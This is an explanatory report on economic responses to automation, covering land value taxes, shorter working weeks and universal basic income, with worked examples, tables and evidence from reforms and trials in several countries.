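A land tax can be hard to pay for people with expensive homes and low incomes, such as a retired couple on a small pension. Supporters of a pure land tax reply that the couple could move, take a lodger or borrow against the house. Governments usually offer gentler options. Denmark lends pensioners the money for their land tax on subsidised terms. Neidle would let owners defer the tax, with modest interest, until they sell or die. Few people have used similar schemes abroad.

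According to Nielsson and colleagues, the Danish reform did not make existing owners more likely to sell, but areas with higher taxes ended up with fewer older homeowners. They infer that older people avoided moving there.

Farmers are another difficult case. Many British farmers earn only about 1 per cent a year on the value of their land, partly because buyers pay extra for the chance of planning permission or for tax advantages. At that rate, a farm worth 5 million pounds would earn 50,000 pounds a year, but a land tax of 1.28 per cent would cost 64,000 pounds at first. Neidle would reduce the tax on actively farmed land.

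In a heavily automated economy, far more people would lack the income to pay the tax. People who owned their home outright and lost their wages at 40 would be in the same position as the retired couple at 80. The government would need to defer the tax or return much of the revenue as regular payments.

### Recent adoptions and plans

Baden-Württemberg, a German state, has based its main property tax on land alone since January 2025. Officials multiply a plot's area by a standard value per square metre, which local committees set from sales. For example, a 500-square-metre plot at 400 euros per square metre is worth 200,000 euros. The state applies a rate of 0.091 per cent to land with mainly residential buildings, which gives 182 euros, and the municipality then applies its own multiplier. If the multiplier is 2.5, the owner pays 455 euros a year, or 0.23 per cent of the site's value. The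 owner of a bungalow pays as much as the owner of a block of flats on an identical plot. The system shows that a state can run a pure land tax, but the rate is far too low to test the effects of a heavy one.

In 2023 Detroit's mayor, Mike Duggan, proposed a split-rate property tax that would cut taxes on buildings and raise them on land. Owners of empty lots and scrapyards would have paid more, and the average homeowner about 17 per cent less. The plan needed a change in state law, and the bills stalled in Michigan's legislature that year.

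Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to Scott's *Andy Burnham Takes the Stage* (2026). Neidle notes that Burnham has supported a land value tax for many years, and did so again in May, but has also backed a tax on the whole value of property. In July, economists urged him to choose the tax on whole property value, at a rate of 1 per cent, as Ingham reports in *Economists tell Burnham to scrap stamp duty and council tax* (2026). Reformers in Britain usually target council tax, an annual charge based on what homes were worth in 1991, and stamp duty, a tax on buying property.

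In Neidle's model, a pure land tax of 1.28 per cent could replace them in England and raise the same 57 billion pounds. At least 63 per cent of people would pay less each year, and households in Blackpool and other poor towns would save about 1,600 pounds. The annual bill for the average home in Kensington and Chelsea, in central London, would rise by about 15,750 pounds. If buyers discounted that increase at 3 per cent, the home would lose 525,000 pounds in value, or about 27 per cent of its price after allowing for the end of stamp duty. Homes in Blackpool might gain 40 to 70 per cent in value.

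These estimates assume full capitalisation, so the Danish result suggests actual price changes might be smaller. The annual bills would still be a problem. Two teachers who had just bought a 520,000-pound flat in Islington, another expensive part of London, would pay 3,600 pounds a year more, about 4 per cent of their after-tax income. Neidle proposes giving recent buyers credit for the stamp duty they paid and phasing in the change over ten years. The teachers' first increase would then be 360 pounds.

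### Would automation make land more valuable?

In *Progress and Poverty*, George imagined inventions that removed all need for human work, and concluded that wages and interest would fall to nothing and landowners would receive everything. If machines do all the work and can also build more machines, workers and machines are no longer scarce, but land and the resources taken from it still are. In a modern version of this argument, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz expect owners of scarce factors such as land to gain as workers lose, and see a tax on those gains as a way to compensate workers without discouraging production.

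Trammell and Patel disagree, arguing that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income today and that this share has stayed flat even though the world has accumulated a great deal of capital. They expect most income to go to the owners of capital instead. Growiec and colleagues also predict that income will go mainly to the owners of compute and robots, but production in their model uses only machines, people and AI, so land cannot become the bottleneck.

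The disagreement depends on how easily people can use more machines in place of more land. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which producers raise the ratio of machines to land when land becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to machines. Suppose land starts with 5 per cent of income and its supply never changes, while the quantity of everything else grows:

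| Elasticity of substitution | Land's share after tenfold growth | Land's share after hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 14% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 1% |

A flat share could result from an elasticity of about 1, or from a lower elasticity if inventors kept finding ways to use less land, such as fertiliser and tall buildings. AI might speed up such inventions. The historical record therefore favours Trammell and Patel, but it comes from a world in which people were scarce too, so we cannot infer from it what happens when land is one of the few things left that machines cannot copy.

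Their figure also fits oil and farmland better than city sites. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger found that rising land prices explain about 80 per cent of the increase in house prices across 14 rich countries since the Second World War. Full automation could raise or lower the value of city land. Richer buyers would bid more for the best locations, and AI companies would need sites with plentiful electricity. But much of the value of land in London or New York comes from being near well-paid jobs. If those jobs disappeared, many people would have less reason to live there and less money to pay for housing.

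Land values also respond to expectations. If investors expect rents to grow, the earlier formula must use the interest rate minus the expected growth rate. A site that rents for 10,000 a year is worth 200,000 at a 5 per cent interest rate, but 333,333 if investors expect the rent to rise by 2 per cent a year. A tax on land value would therefore collect more as soon as investors believed that automation would raise land rents, years before rents had risen much, while revenue from a tax on rental income would grow only as rents rose.

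At today's values, a land tax could not support a large income floor. Private American land, which Altman valued at 30 trillion dollars in 2021, would earn 1.2 trillion a year at a 4 per cent return. That was about 6 per cent of national income at the time, and a tax that took all of it would raise about a sixth of what American governments now collect. Korinek and Lockwood think that taxes on fixed factors, which include land, radio spectrum rights and unique datasets, raise limited revenue today but become more useful as wages shrink.

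A government can introduce the tax before it knows how land's share of income will change. The tax would remain a modest supplement to other revenue if that share stayed at 6 per cent, but could pay for most government spending if it rose to 34 per cent. It would also fall on foreign owners of AI who used their profits to buy land in countries that import AI services.

### Who owns the land

A land tax redistributes less from the very rich than a tax on shares, because homes are spread more widely. The Federal Reserve's estimates of American household wealth show roughly this pattern in the mid-2020s:

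| Wealth group | Share of the value of homes | Share of company shares and funds | Share of all wealth after debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 13% | 50% | 31% |
| Next 9% | 31% | 37% | 36% |
| Next 40% | 44% | 12% | 30% |
| Poorest half | 12% | 1% | 3% |

If a tax on the land under homes raised 100 billion dollars, the government paid it out equally, and land were the same fraction of every home's value, the poorest half would pay 12 billion and receive 50 billion, a net gain of 38 billion. The richest 1 per cent would lose 12 billion on net. If the government raised the same amount by taxing shares instead, the poorest half would gain 49 billion and the richest 1 per cent would lose 49 billion. Land usually makes up a larger share of the price of expensive homes, so the land tax would be somewhat more progressive than in this example. But Neidle finds that adding a higher rate of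 2 per cent on English sites worth more than 2 million pounds would raise less than a billion pounds, because there are so few such sites.

These figures leave out the land under offices, factories, data centres and rented housing. The owners of that land are much richer on average than homeowners, so a tax on all land would raise a larger share of its revenue from the richest households than a tax on home sites alone.

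A land tax can take a larger share of wealth from owners with mortgages than from those without. Suppose a family owns a 300,000-dollar home, half of it land, and owes 250,000. A 5 per cent land tax that halved the price of the land would reduce the home's value to 225,000, turning the family's 50,000 of wealth into a debt of 25,000. A rich owner of the same home without a mortgage would also lose 75,000, but this would be a small share of their wealth. In the International Monetary Fund paper *Equity and Efficiency Effects of Land Value Taxation*, Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey (2022) show that efficiency alone would justify taxing away the whole value of land, but a government concerned with fairness may prefer a lower tax, depending on which households own the land.

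## Shorter working hours

A shorter working week would let workers take some of the gains from automation as time, rather than having governments tax owners and pass the money on. Many supporters also expect a shorter week to spread the remaining jobs among more people. Sanders wants to require a 32-hour week at full pay, and OpenAI has suggested trials of one. But people use "a shorter week" to mean three different policies.

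Suppose a bakery employs ten people for 40 hours a week and pays each of them 1,000 dollars a week. Its weekly sales are 20,000 dollars. Wages cost 10,000, ingredients 4,000, and rent and ovens another 4,000, which leaves a profit of 2,000.

If the week falls to 32 hours at the same weekly pay, an hour of work costs the bakery 25 per cent more. France and Portugal have passed laws of this kind. If hourly pay stays the same, each person earns 800 dollars a week. Since January 2019, full-time metalworkers in Germany have been able to choose a 28-hour week for up to two years, usually with a proportional cut in pay.

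Under work-sharing, the employer keeps the total number of hours fixed and divides them among more people. Volkswagen did this in 1994, when it had far more staff than work. It cut the week from 36 to 28.8 hours, and annual pay by somewhat less, instead of dismissing about 30,000 people. An employer can combine work-sharing with either pay rule, and the rule decides who pays for it:

| | Weekly pay | Cost of an hour | Staff needed for 400 hours | Wage bill | Profit |
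|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1,000 | 25 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 32 hours, same weekly pay | 1,000 | 31.25 | 12.5 | 12,500 | −500 |
| 32 hours, same hourly pay | 800 | 25 | 12.5 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Some four-day weeks don't reduce working hours, because the employer fits 40 hours into four ten-hour days. *Working time reduction and its impact on productivity* (2026), a review of 75 studies for the EU agency Eurofound, includes these compressed weeks alongside real cuts in hours.

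### Prices, profits and hiring

If the bakery kept weekly pay the same and its output fell by a fifth, it would take in 16,000 dollars a week and spend 17,200. If it instead hired 2.5 people to make up the lost hours, it would lose 500 dollars a week. It could then restore its old profit by raising prices by 12.5 per cent, provided customers kept buying as much. In general, the price rise needed is 25 per cent multiplied by the share of revenue that goes on wages. A care home that spends 70 per cent of its revenue on wages would have to charge 17.5 per cent more, and many of the people paying would be workers.

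The bakers could also work faster. If they made 25 per cent more bread an hour, neither prices nor profits would have to change, but nobody would get a new job. Or the bakery could buy a machine. If one can do 40 hours of a baker's work for 1,100 dollars a week, it isn't worth buying while those hours cost 1,000 dollars, but it is once they cost 1,250.

Over time, employers can hold back pay rises. If hourly pay would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year, a freeze would bring it back to the level it would have reached without the shorter week after about 11 years. By then the workers would have paid for the shorter week themselves, much as if they had accepted a pay cut at the start.

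### Is there a fixed amount of work?

In 1983 Portugal limited overtime by decree, citing the need to "distribute existing work among as many employees as possible". This assumes that the amount of work is fixed, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. They object that the amount depends on what work costs and how much people spend. If an hour of work becomes 25 per cent more expensive, employers will want fewer hours, so there is less work to share. When more people find jobs, they spend their wages and create work for others.

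Firms also cannot easily replace one worker's hours with another's. In 2014, France introduced a minimum working week of 24 hours, roughly the reverse of work-sharing. Carry (2026), in *The Effects of the Legal Minimum Working Time*, found that affected firms used fewer hours in total, and that men working longer hours replaced women working part-time. The firms did not treat two half-time workers as equivalent to one full-time worker.

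The evidence on hours cuts mostly supports the objection. *The employment effects of working time reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2023) studied five national reforms in Europe between 1995 and 2007 and found that hours fell and hourly wages rose, but employment did not increase. A wider review, *Working less for more* (Hanbury et al., 2023), found small positive effects on employment and unclear effects on productivity.

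Automation would strengthen one half of the objection and weaken the other. Employers who can buy a machine instead respond more strongly to higher wages, so the amount of work would be even less fixed than it is now. Evidence from Portugal hints at this. *Working Hour Reform, Labor Demand and Productivity* (2022), an earlier paper by Kentaro Asai, found that after the country shortened its working week, workplaces in machinery-heavy industries cut jobs but their sales did not fall.

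The other half is the expectation that new work will appear for anyone who loses a job. Under full automation, it would appear only where customers insist on a person. If demand for human carers or musicians hardly depended on price, the amount of work would be close to fixed, and sharing it out would make sense. Sharing it at the same hourly pay would also avoid giving employers a reason to buy machines. Under partial automation, by contrast, the people doing the essential tasks that machines can't do are the bottleneck, so cutting their hours would reduce the output of everything that depends on them.

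Higher hourly pay does not reduce employment in every model. *Exploring policy responses to labour-saving technologies* (D'Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues, 2025) simulates automation in France. In the simulation, cutting the working week from 35 to 30 hours at full pay lowers unemployment, partly because the model assumes that spending drives output.

### What happened in Portugal, France and Germany

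A 1996 Portuguese reform lowered the standard week from 44 hours to 42 in 1997 and 40 in 1998, and forbade employers to cut monthly salaries. Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024), in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours*, compared firms that had at least one affected worker with firms that had none. Hours per worker fell by 6 per cent at the affected firms, and hourly pay rose by about as much. Firms mostly hired fewer people instead of dismissing staff, which is difficult under Portuguese law.

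Sales per hour rose by 4.4 per cent, which offset much of the increase in wages, and Asai and colleagues found no sign that firms raised prices. In a 2010 study of the same reform, Raposo and van Ours found that employment grew faster in the local labour markets it affected most. But Asai and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they excluded firms that had probably already cut their hours under earlier union agreements.

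France cut its working week from 39 hours to 35 at the same pay, hoping to reduce unemployment. Firms with at least 20 workers had to comply in 2000 and smaller ones in 2002. The government also gave firms that adopted the 35-hour week permanent cuts in payroll taxes, concentrated on jobs near the minimum wage (Askenazy, 2013, *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012*).

In *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity*, Carry, Montialoux and colleagues (2026) compared firms with 22 to 48 employees, which had to adopt the shorter week in 2000, with firms of 10 to 18, which had two more years. They used differences in firms' staffing to separate the effect of the shorter week from that of the tax cuts, since firms with many full-time staff had more hours to cut and firms with many low-paid staff received more tax relief.

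| | Portugal | France, with the tax cuts | France, estimate without the tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal week | 44 to 40 hours | 39 to 35 hours | 39 to 35 hours |
| Number of jobs | −2% | No change | −4% |
| Total hours worked | −9% | −6% | −9.5% |
| Output | −4% (sales) | −1% (value added) | −1.6% (value added) |

The tax cuts therefore saved the jobs that the shorter week would have cost, and each job saved cost the government 63 per cent of a year's gross wage. Particle.news' *France Reappraises Jospin's 35-Hour Workweek Legacy* reports that official French studies attribute 300,000 to 400,000 jobs to the reform. The budget ministry has put the cost at 11 to 13 billion euros a year since 2006, or about 34,000 euros a year for each job. The findings of Carry and colleagues suggest that any jobs gained came from the tax cuts.

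French workers also bore part of the cost of their shorter hours. Moving from 39 to 35 hours at the same weekly pay raises hourly pay by 11.4 per cent. At firms that switched because of the law, hourly pay rose by only about 5 per cent relative to other firms, partly because pay had slipped back between the announcement and the start.

Germany cut hours by negotiation, one industry at a time. In 1984 the metalworkers' union, IG Metall, went on strike for seven weeks for a 35-hour week. The settlement lowered the week from 40 hours to 38.5 in 1985, and later agreements reached 35 in 1995. In a 1999 study, Jennifer Hunt compared industries that cut hours at different times. She found that hourly pay rose enough to keep monthly pay roughly level, and that employment did not increase as the unions had hoped.

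### Four-day-week trials

The trials of the past decade look much more encouraging. The largest, by Wen Fan and co-authors in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025, covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, according to Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being*. Employees kept their full pay for six months. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved, while 12 comparison companies saw no such pattern. Fan told Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* that she had wondered whether rushing to finish their work would make people more stressed, but the opposite happened.

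Average working hours in the four-day week trials fell by less than a full day a week. Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?* notes that they fell from 39.2 to 34.0 at the participating companies, or 13 per cent. Keeping output level would have required 15 per cent more work per hour, compared with 25 per cent for a cut from 40 hours to 32.

In Britain, 61 organisations with about 2,900 workers took part in a six-month trial of a four-day week in 2022. Autonomy's *The UK's four-day week pilot one year on* reports that at least 54 were still running the policy a year later and 31 had made it permanent. Every manager the researchers consulted called the effect positive, but only 28 of the 61 organisations took part in the follow-up.

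In Iceland's trials between 2015 and 2019, about 2,500 workers, mostly in the public sector, went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36. Loku, a company blog, reports that output and service quality held up or improved in most workplaces, and that unions then negotiated shorter hours for roughly 86 per cent of the working population. That figure includes people who only gained the right to negotiate them, many of the agreed cuts were an hour a week or less, and Iceland did not adopt a four-day week.

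The evidence is weakest on output. Juliet Schor, an economist at Boston College who worked on the trials, told TechTarget that many of the firms have no productivity data and described the results as "self-reports of companies saying this innovation is working". Most of the firms were white-collar. The British trial included only three manufacturers, and engineers have been speeding up manufacturing work for a century. The companies in Fan's trial also reorganised their work beforehand to make it more efficient, so cutting meetings may have produced gains that a company could also get while keeping a five-day week. Supporters can reply that staff give up meetings willingly only if they get the time back.

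The companies were volunteers as well. Stronge, Burchell and Frayne (2025) argue in *Critics of shorter working week trials consistently miss the mark* that an economist's call for control groups, ideally chosen at random, rests on "outdated assumptions" about how to test an innovation. Schor concedes that a randomised trial would be better and asks how anyone could persuade companies to join one. That is a fair defence of running the trials, but it does not show that their results would predict the effects of a law.

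The effects of shorter hours can depend heavily on whether firms choose them. In Portugal, some firms had cut their hours through collective agreements before the 1996 law forced others to do so. Asai and colleagues found that these firms lost neither jobs nor sales, and that their productivity rose exactly in line with hourly pay. The firms that the law forced to cut hours lost both jobs and sales. The firms that found the change easy had already made it, and the companies in the trials probably resemble them.

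### Where the law stands in late 2026

Spain's government proposed in 2025 to cut the working week from 40 hours to 37.5 at the same pay, which would have raised the cost of an hour's work by 6.7 per cent. Parliament rejected the bill. Carry and colleagues point out that, unlike the French law, it offered employers no help with the cost. El Plural's *El Gobierno se deja una larga lista de medidas laborales pendientes* (2026) blames the failure of Spain's labour reforms on disagreements within the governing coalition as well as opposition in Congress. What was left of the plan lapsed when parliament was dissolved in October, according to Qué!'s *El 29-N deja en el aire la jornada de 37,5 horas* (2026). The conservative People's Party won the election of 29 November and has an absolute majority together with the far-right Vox, according to Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría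 absoluta con Vox* (2026). Both parties voted against the bill, so a new attempt is unlikely soon.

Three Latin American countries have gone further, passing laws to shorten the working week at the same pay and without payroll tax cuts. Colombia's 2021 law cuts it from 48 hours to 42, Chile's 2023 law from 45 to 40, and Mexico's 2026 law from 48 to 40. Brazil was still debating a cut in July. Rangel (2026), in *Nota de Política Pública*, calculates that if Brazil capped the formal week at 36 hours instead of 44, it would need to produce about 8.5 per cent more from the same people and machines to keep national output unchanged.

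These countries start from long working weeks, so a cut in hours reduces output less than it would where weeks are shorter. Studies of particular occupations typically find that output rises steadily with hours up to a point and then more slowly, because people get tired. Going from 48 hours to 40 removes the least productive hours, while a law that went from 40 to 32 would remove more productive ones.

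### Why Keynes's fifteen-hour week never came

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people would work about fifteen hours a week. He was right about living standards, as American output per person in 2024 was 7.8 times its 1930 level. But full-time workers in the United States still average around 42 hours a week, according to Boston College.

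Stella (2026), in the personal blog essay *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?*, calculates that an hour of work in American business now produces two and a half times as much as in 1973, so 16 hours produce what 40 did then. But an hour's pay for private-sector workers who are not managers or supervisors buys only 19 per cent more, excluding housing costs, so they must work 34 hours to buy what 40 hours' pay bought in 1973. At that pay, someone working Keynes's 15 hours could buy about 45 per cent of what a full-time worker could buy in 1973.

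Stella attributes about a fifth of the difference between output and pay to owners of capital and about two-fifths to a widening gap between high-paid and ordinary workers. She cannot separate the rest, which includes employers' spending on benefits. The exact numbers depend on which workers and prices she counts, but her argument explains something Keynes overlooked, that most people do not receive the average he forecast.

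Other explanations concern the people who did get richer. Keynes noted that some wants come from people comparing themselves with others, and nobody can satisfy those by growing richer along with everyone else. Many well-paid jobs reward long hours disproportionately, as in law firms that promote the people who bill the most hours. American employers pay for health insurance per worker rather than per hour, so one person working 60 hours a week costs them less than two working 30.

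Institutions also affect working hours, because few people can set their own. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, partly because of strong unions, long holidays and more part-time work. This difference suggests that Keynes's forecast didn't fail only because people always prefer money to time.

### Who gets the free time

Office workers can often shorten their week by dropping tasks that add little. A nurse, a bus driver or a shop assistant has to be present, so the employer must pay somebody else to cover the missing hours. If public hospitals and schools also shorten the working week, taxpayers bear that cost. People who drive for an app or run a small shop have no employer to maintain their pay when they work less.

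A law that applies to everyone can also end up favouring the better-off, as happened in France. Roussille, Carry and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks*, found that firms hired enough extra managers and professionals to make up for the shorter hours of those employees, whose earnings did not change. Lower-skilled workers lost both jobs and earnings. The reform raised hourly pay, as its supporters intended, but firms' output fell. Lower total pay for lower-skilled workers accounted for 70 per cent of that fall, and lower profits accounted for the other 30 per cent.

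Part-time workers can lose out when the standard week is shortened without a pay cut. Someone who already works 32 hours for 800 dollars gains nothing when a full-time colleague's week falls to 32 hours with pay still at 1,000 dollars. To treat them equally, the employer would have to raise the part-timer's pay by 25 per cent. But a shorter standard week may also draw in people who cannot work a full one, such as parents. *Labour supply and welfare effects of the four-day work week scenarios*, a simulation for the EU, finds that employed people work less but more people take jobs, especially in eastern and southern Europe.

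Leisure is already distributed differently from income. Since the 1960s, Americans with less education have gained more leisure than graduates, partly because fewer of them have jobs. If an unemployed person's whole day counts as leisure, they look better off by that measure than a surgeon who works 60 hours a week. A fair comparison has to separate free time that people chose from free time they have because they couldn't find enough paid work.

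A shorter week at full pay also redistributes less as labour's share of income falls. If every employer cut the week from 40 hours to 32 and hired people to replace the lost hours, wage bills would rise by 25 per cent, which is the most that workers as a group could gain. A tax on capital income moves in the opposite direction:

| Labour share of national income | Extra wages from a 32-hour week at full pay | Revenue from a 30% tax on capital income |
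|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% of national income | 12% |
| 20% | 5% | 24% |
| 5% | 1.25% | 28.5% |

These figures assume that output stays the same and that employers hire people instead of buying machines, so the real gain from shorter hours would be smaller. As Stella notes, the poorest tenth of American households already live mostly on government benefits, so a shorter week does little for them now. If only one adult in five had a job, most of the others would be in the same position.

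Under full automation, a law requiring full pay for 32 hours would destroy the jobs it covered. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 at full pay raises a wage of 10 dollars an hour to 12.50, and no employer will pay that if a machine does the task for 10. People could still share the work that customers want a human to do, at the same hourly pay. Stella counts company and a sense of being needed among the things a wage provides, and a few hours of work a week might give many more people both. Most of their income would have to come from somewhere else.

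## A universal income floor

If a few hours of paid work cannot support people, a government can guarantee them an income directly. There are five main ways to provide such an income floor:

- A universal basic income (UBI) pays every person the same amount, without conditions.
- A negative income tax pays people whose income is below a threshold and taxes people above it. The payment shrinks as income rises.
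- A targeted minimum income tops up the income of poor households to a set level, usually after officials have checked what they earn and own.
- Universal basic capital (UBC) gives every person an equal stake in productive assets, usually one they cannot sell, and they live on the returns.
- A public fund owns assets on behalf of citizens and pays them a dividend.

Returns on capital rise and fall, so universal basic capital (UBC) and a public fund guarantee a minimum income only if the government makes up the shortfall in bad years.

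### Two names for the same floor

Suppose a government pays everyone a UBI of 12,000 a year and taxes all other income at 40 per cent. Someone who earns 10,000 pays 4,000 in tax, receives 12,000 and ends up with 18,000. A negative income tax could guarantee 12,000 and withdraw 40 cents of it for each dollar earned. The same person would pay no tax, receive 8,000 and also have 18,000. The payment reaches zero at the break-even income of 12,000 ÷ 0.4, or 30,000. People who earn more than that pay 40 per cent tax on the income above it.

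| Income | UBI received | Tax paid with the UBI | Negative income tax | Disposable income either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 0 | receives 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | receives 8,000 | 18,000 |
| 20,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | receives 4,000 | 24,000 |
| 40,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 | pays 4,000 | 36,000 |
| 80,000 | 12,000 | 32,000 | pays 20,000 | 60,000 |

The UBI appears to cost 60,000 and the negative income tax 24,000, although each person ends up with the same money under both. Critics who call a UBI unaffordable often quote the larger figure. The practical difference is timing, because a UBI reaches someone who loses a job in March without the government needing to know about the job loss, whereas under a negative income tax the government has to track earnings during the year to do the same.

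A targeted minimum income of 12,000 would cost only 14,000 here, with 12,000 going to the first person and 2,000 to the second. But the second person, who earns 10,000, would end up with no more money than the first, because people would gain nothing from their first 12,000 of earnings.

These differences shrink as wages disappear. If one owner received the whole 150,000 and the other four people earned nothing, a targeted minimum income and the negative income tax would each pay out 48,000, and the owner would keep 102,000 under all three schemes. Targeting therefore matters most while many people still have modest earnings.

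### What a floor costs

Paying everyone a floor worth a quarter of average income takes a quarter of all income in tax. With N people and an average income of m, the payments total N × m ÷ 4, and total income is N × m. In the example above, the floor is 40 per cent of the average income of 30,000, so the tax rate is 40 per cent.

American taxes already raise about 25 per cent of output, so a floor costing that much would roughly double them if the government kept all its other programmes. Raising a quarter of national income from only the 58 per cent that appears on individual tax returns would take a rate of 43 per cent on top of existing taxes. If people produced a tenth less in response, the rate would have to be 48 per cent to fund the same payment.

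Scrapping existing benefits would not save enough money to fund a universal income floor. The OECD (2017) calculated how large a flat payment four countries could afford, without spending more than before, if they abolished most working-age benefits and the tax-free allowance on income.

| Country | Monthly payment per adult | Poverty line for a single person | People who would fall into poverty | People who would escape it |
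|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | €1,074 | 3% | 2% |
| France | €456 | €909 | 5% | 2% |
| Italy | €158 | €737 | 4% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | £230 | £702 | 7% | 2% |

Replacing current benefits with a flat payment would raise poverty in Britain from 10 to 15 per cent of people in working-age households. Many of those who lost money would be early retirees and others whose current benefits are well above the flat payment. According to Public Finance Focus' *Universal basic income would not reduce poverty, OECD concludes* (2017), current benefit spending could not pay for a basic income close to the poverty line in any of 23 countries. A basic income would help people whom existing programmes miss, as the OECD working paper *Mechanics of replacing benefits systems with a basic income* points out, but it would be an expensive way to reduce poverty.

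The OECD's result is a strong argument against replacing the welfare state with a UBI at no extra cost. It applies less to a floor funded by new taxes on capital, or to an economy in which most households would qualify for benefits anyway.

### What the experiments found

Researchers have learned most about the effect on work from four cases:

| Place | Who received money | Payment | Effect on employment |
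|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month for three years | 4.1 percentage points fewer in the labour force |
| Germany | 107 people living alone, aged 21 to 40 | €1,200 a month for three years | None detected |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years, in place of benefits | None detected |
| Alaska | Nearly all residents | Typically $1,000 to $2,000 a year, with no end date | None detected |

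OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the American trial. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, compared the recipients with 2,000 similar people who got 50 dollars a month. The payments raised household income by about 40 per cent. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours less a week. Recipients' own income, excluding the payments, fell by about 1,800 dollars a year, and their household's other income fell by 28 cents for each dollar they received.

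Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about pay and conditions and could rule out even small improvements in job quality, although supporters of a basic income often expect it to help people find better jobs. Recipients were no more likely to have started a business. They were happier than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. Still, the extra money let people consume more and work a little less, and the tax revenue lost was small.

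In Germany, *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared recipients with 1,580 people who got no monthly payments. About 3 per cent of recipients switched to part-time work, and average hours fell by 1.3 a week. The government lost about 90 euros a month per recipient in tax and social insurance, or 7.5 per cent of the payment. All of these changes could be due to chance. With so few recipients, the study could only rule out employment effects larger than 5 percentage points in either direction, so its result is compatible with the American one.

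The Finnish experiment paid people roughly the same amount as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced, but let them keep the payment if they found work. It therefore increased the reward for taking a job but gave people little extra money while they were unemployed. A 2022 study by Jouko Verho and colleagues found no effect on employment.

Alaska's dividend is the only permanent scheme of the four and covers the whole state, but it is too small to live on. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in 2022 that it did not change employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Residents spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which creates jobs and may offset any fall in people's willingness to work.

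Trial size also seems to affect the result. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the 30 randomised trials with published results on work, but fell by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients. The larger trials deserve more weight because many of the small ones lost track of a lot of participants.

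### From a trial to a permanent scheme

A three-year payment is a poor reason to leave a career, because the recipient will need a wage again in the fourth year. Trials may therefore understate the effect of a permanent floor. The effects in the American trial grew over time, which also suggests this. However, recipients spent nearly all the money as it arrived, so their response may be closer to the response to a permanent payment than economic theory suggests. In theory, someone planning over a 40-year working life would treat the 36,000 dollars as only 900 a year and hardly react to it.

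A more serious limitation is that outsiders paid for the trial. About 140,000 private donors covered the cost of the German trial, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, so no recipient faced a higher tax rate to pay for it. In a permanent scheme, most people with average or higher earnings would lose money, and everyone would keep less of each extra dollar they earned.

Daruich and Fernández (2022), in *Universal Basic Income*, use a simulated American economy to show how much this matters. In the model, every adult receives $1,000 a month in 2020 prices. People choose how much to work and save, and parents choose how much to invest in their children's skills. The last column gives the change in adults' well-being as an equivalent change in consumption.

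| Who receives the payment and who pays | Hours worked | Investment in children's skills | Well-being of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generation, and nobody pays | −9.6% | +6.7% | +27% |
| One generation, which pays through higher taxes | −17.1% | −3.2% | −4% |
| Everyone, permanently, through a tax on wages | −21.3% | −11.5% | −6% |

The case in which nobody pays for the UBI resembles the trials, and considered alone it would make a UBI look excellent. Once everyone pays, the average marginal tax rate on wages rises by about 35 percentage points. The stock of capital eventually falls by 27 per cent and output by 20 per cent. The payment costs 18 per cent of output at the start and eventually 28 per cent, because the economy has shrunk. Inequality of after-tax income, measured by the variance of its logarithm, falls by half. But someone choosing which economy to be born into would give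 up 22 per cent of their consumption to avoid the one with the UBI.

Future generations lose the most because their parents invest less in their skills and leave them less money. Parents invest less because the government taxes the earnings from those skills more heavily. When Daruich and Fernández hold children's skills fixed, the long-run loss halves. When they hold the capital stock and interest rate constant, adults gain from the UBI. The results also depend on how strongly people's hours respond to pay. With a weaker response, adults lose 2 per cent and future generations lose 12 per cent.

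In Daruich and Fernández's model, paying for the UBI with a tax on spending makes every generation better off on average. They attribute the gain to the switch from taxing wages to taxing spending, and find that the UBI itself reduces it. In a version where automation makes people lose their jobs more often, adults lose less from the UBI than in the standard version, but later generations lose more.

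The model describes an economy that runs on skilled workers, and Daruich and Fernández say they did not design it to study automation. If machines did all the work, nobody's pay would depend on skills, so the loss from lower skills would disappear. The loss from a smaller capital stock would remain, and its size would depend on how the government taxed capital.

### Who ends up with the money

People can lose part of a payment to landlords or employers. Suppose a town has a fixed number of flats and tenants spend 30 per cent of their income on rent. If every tenant's income rises by 1,000 a month and they keep spending the same share, they bid rents up by 300 a month, so landlords receive 30 per cent of the money. If builders can add flats at the old cost, rents hardly change.

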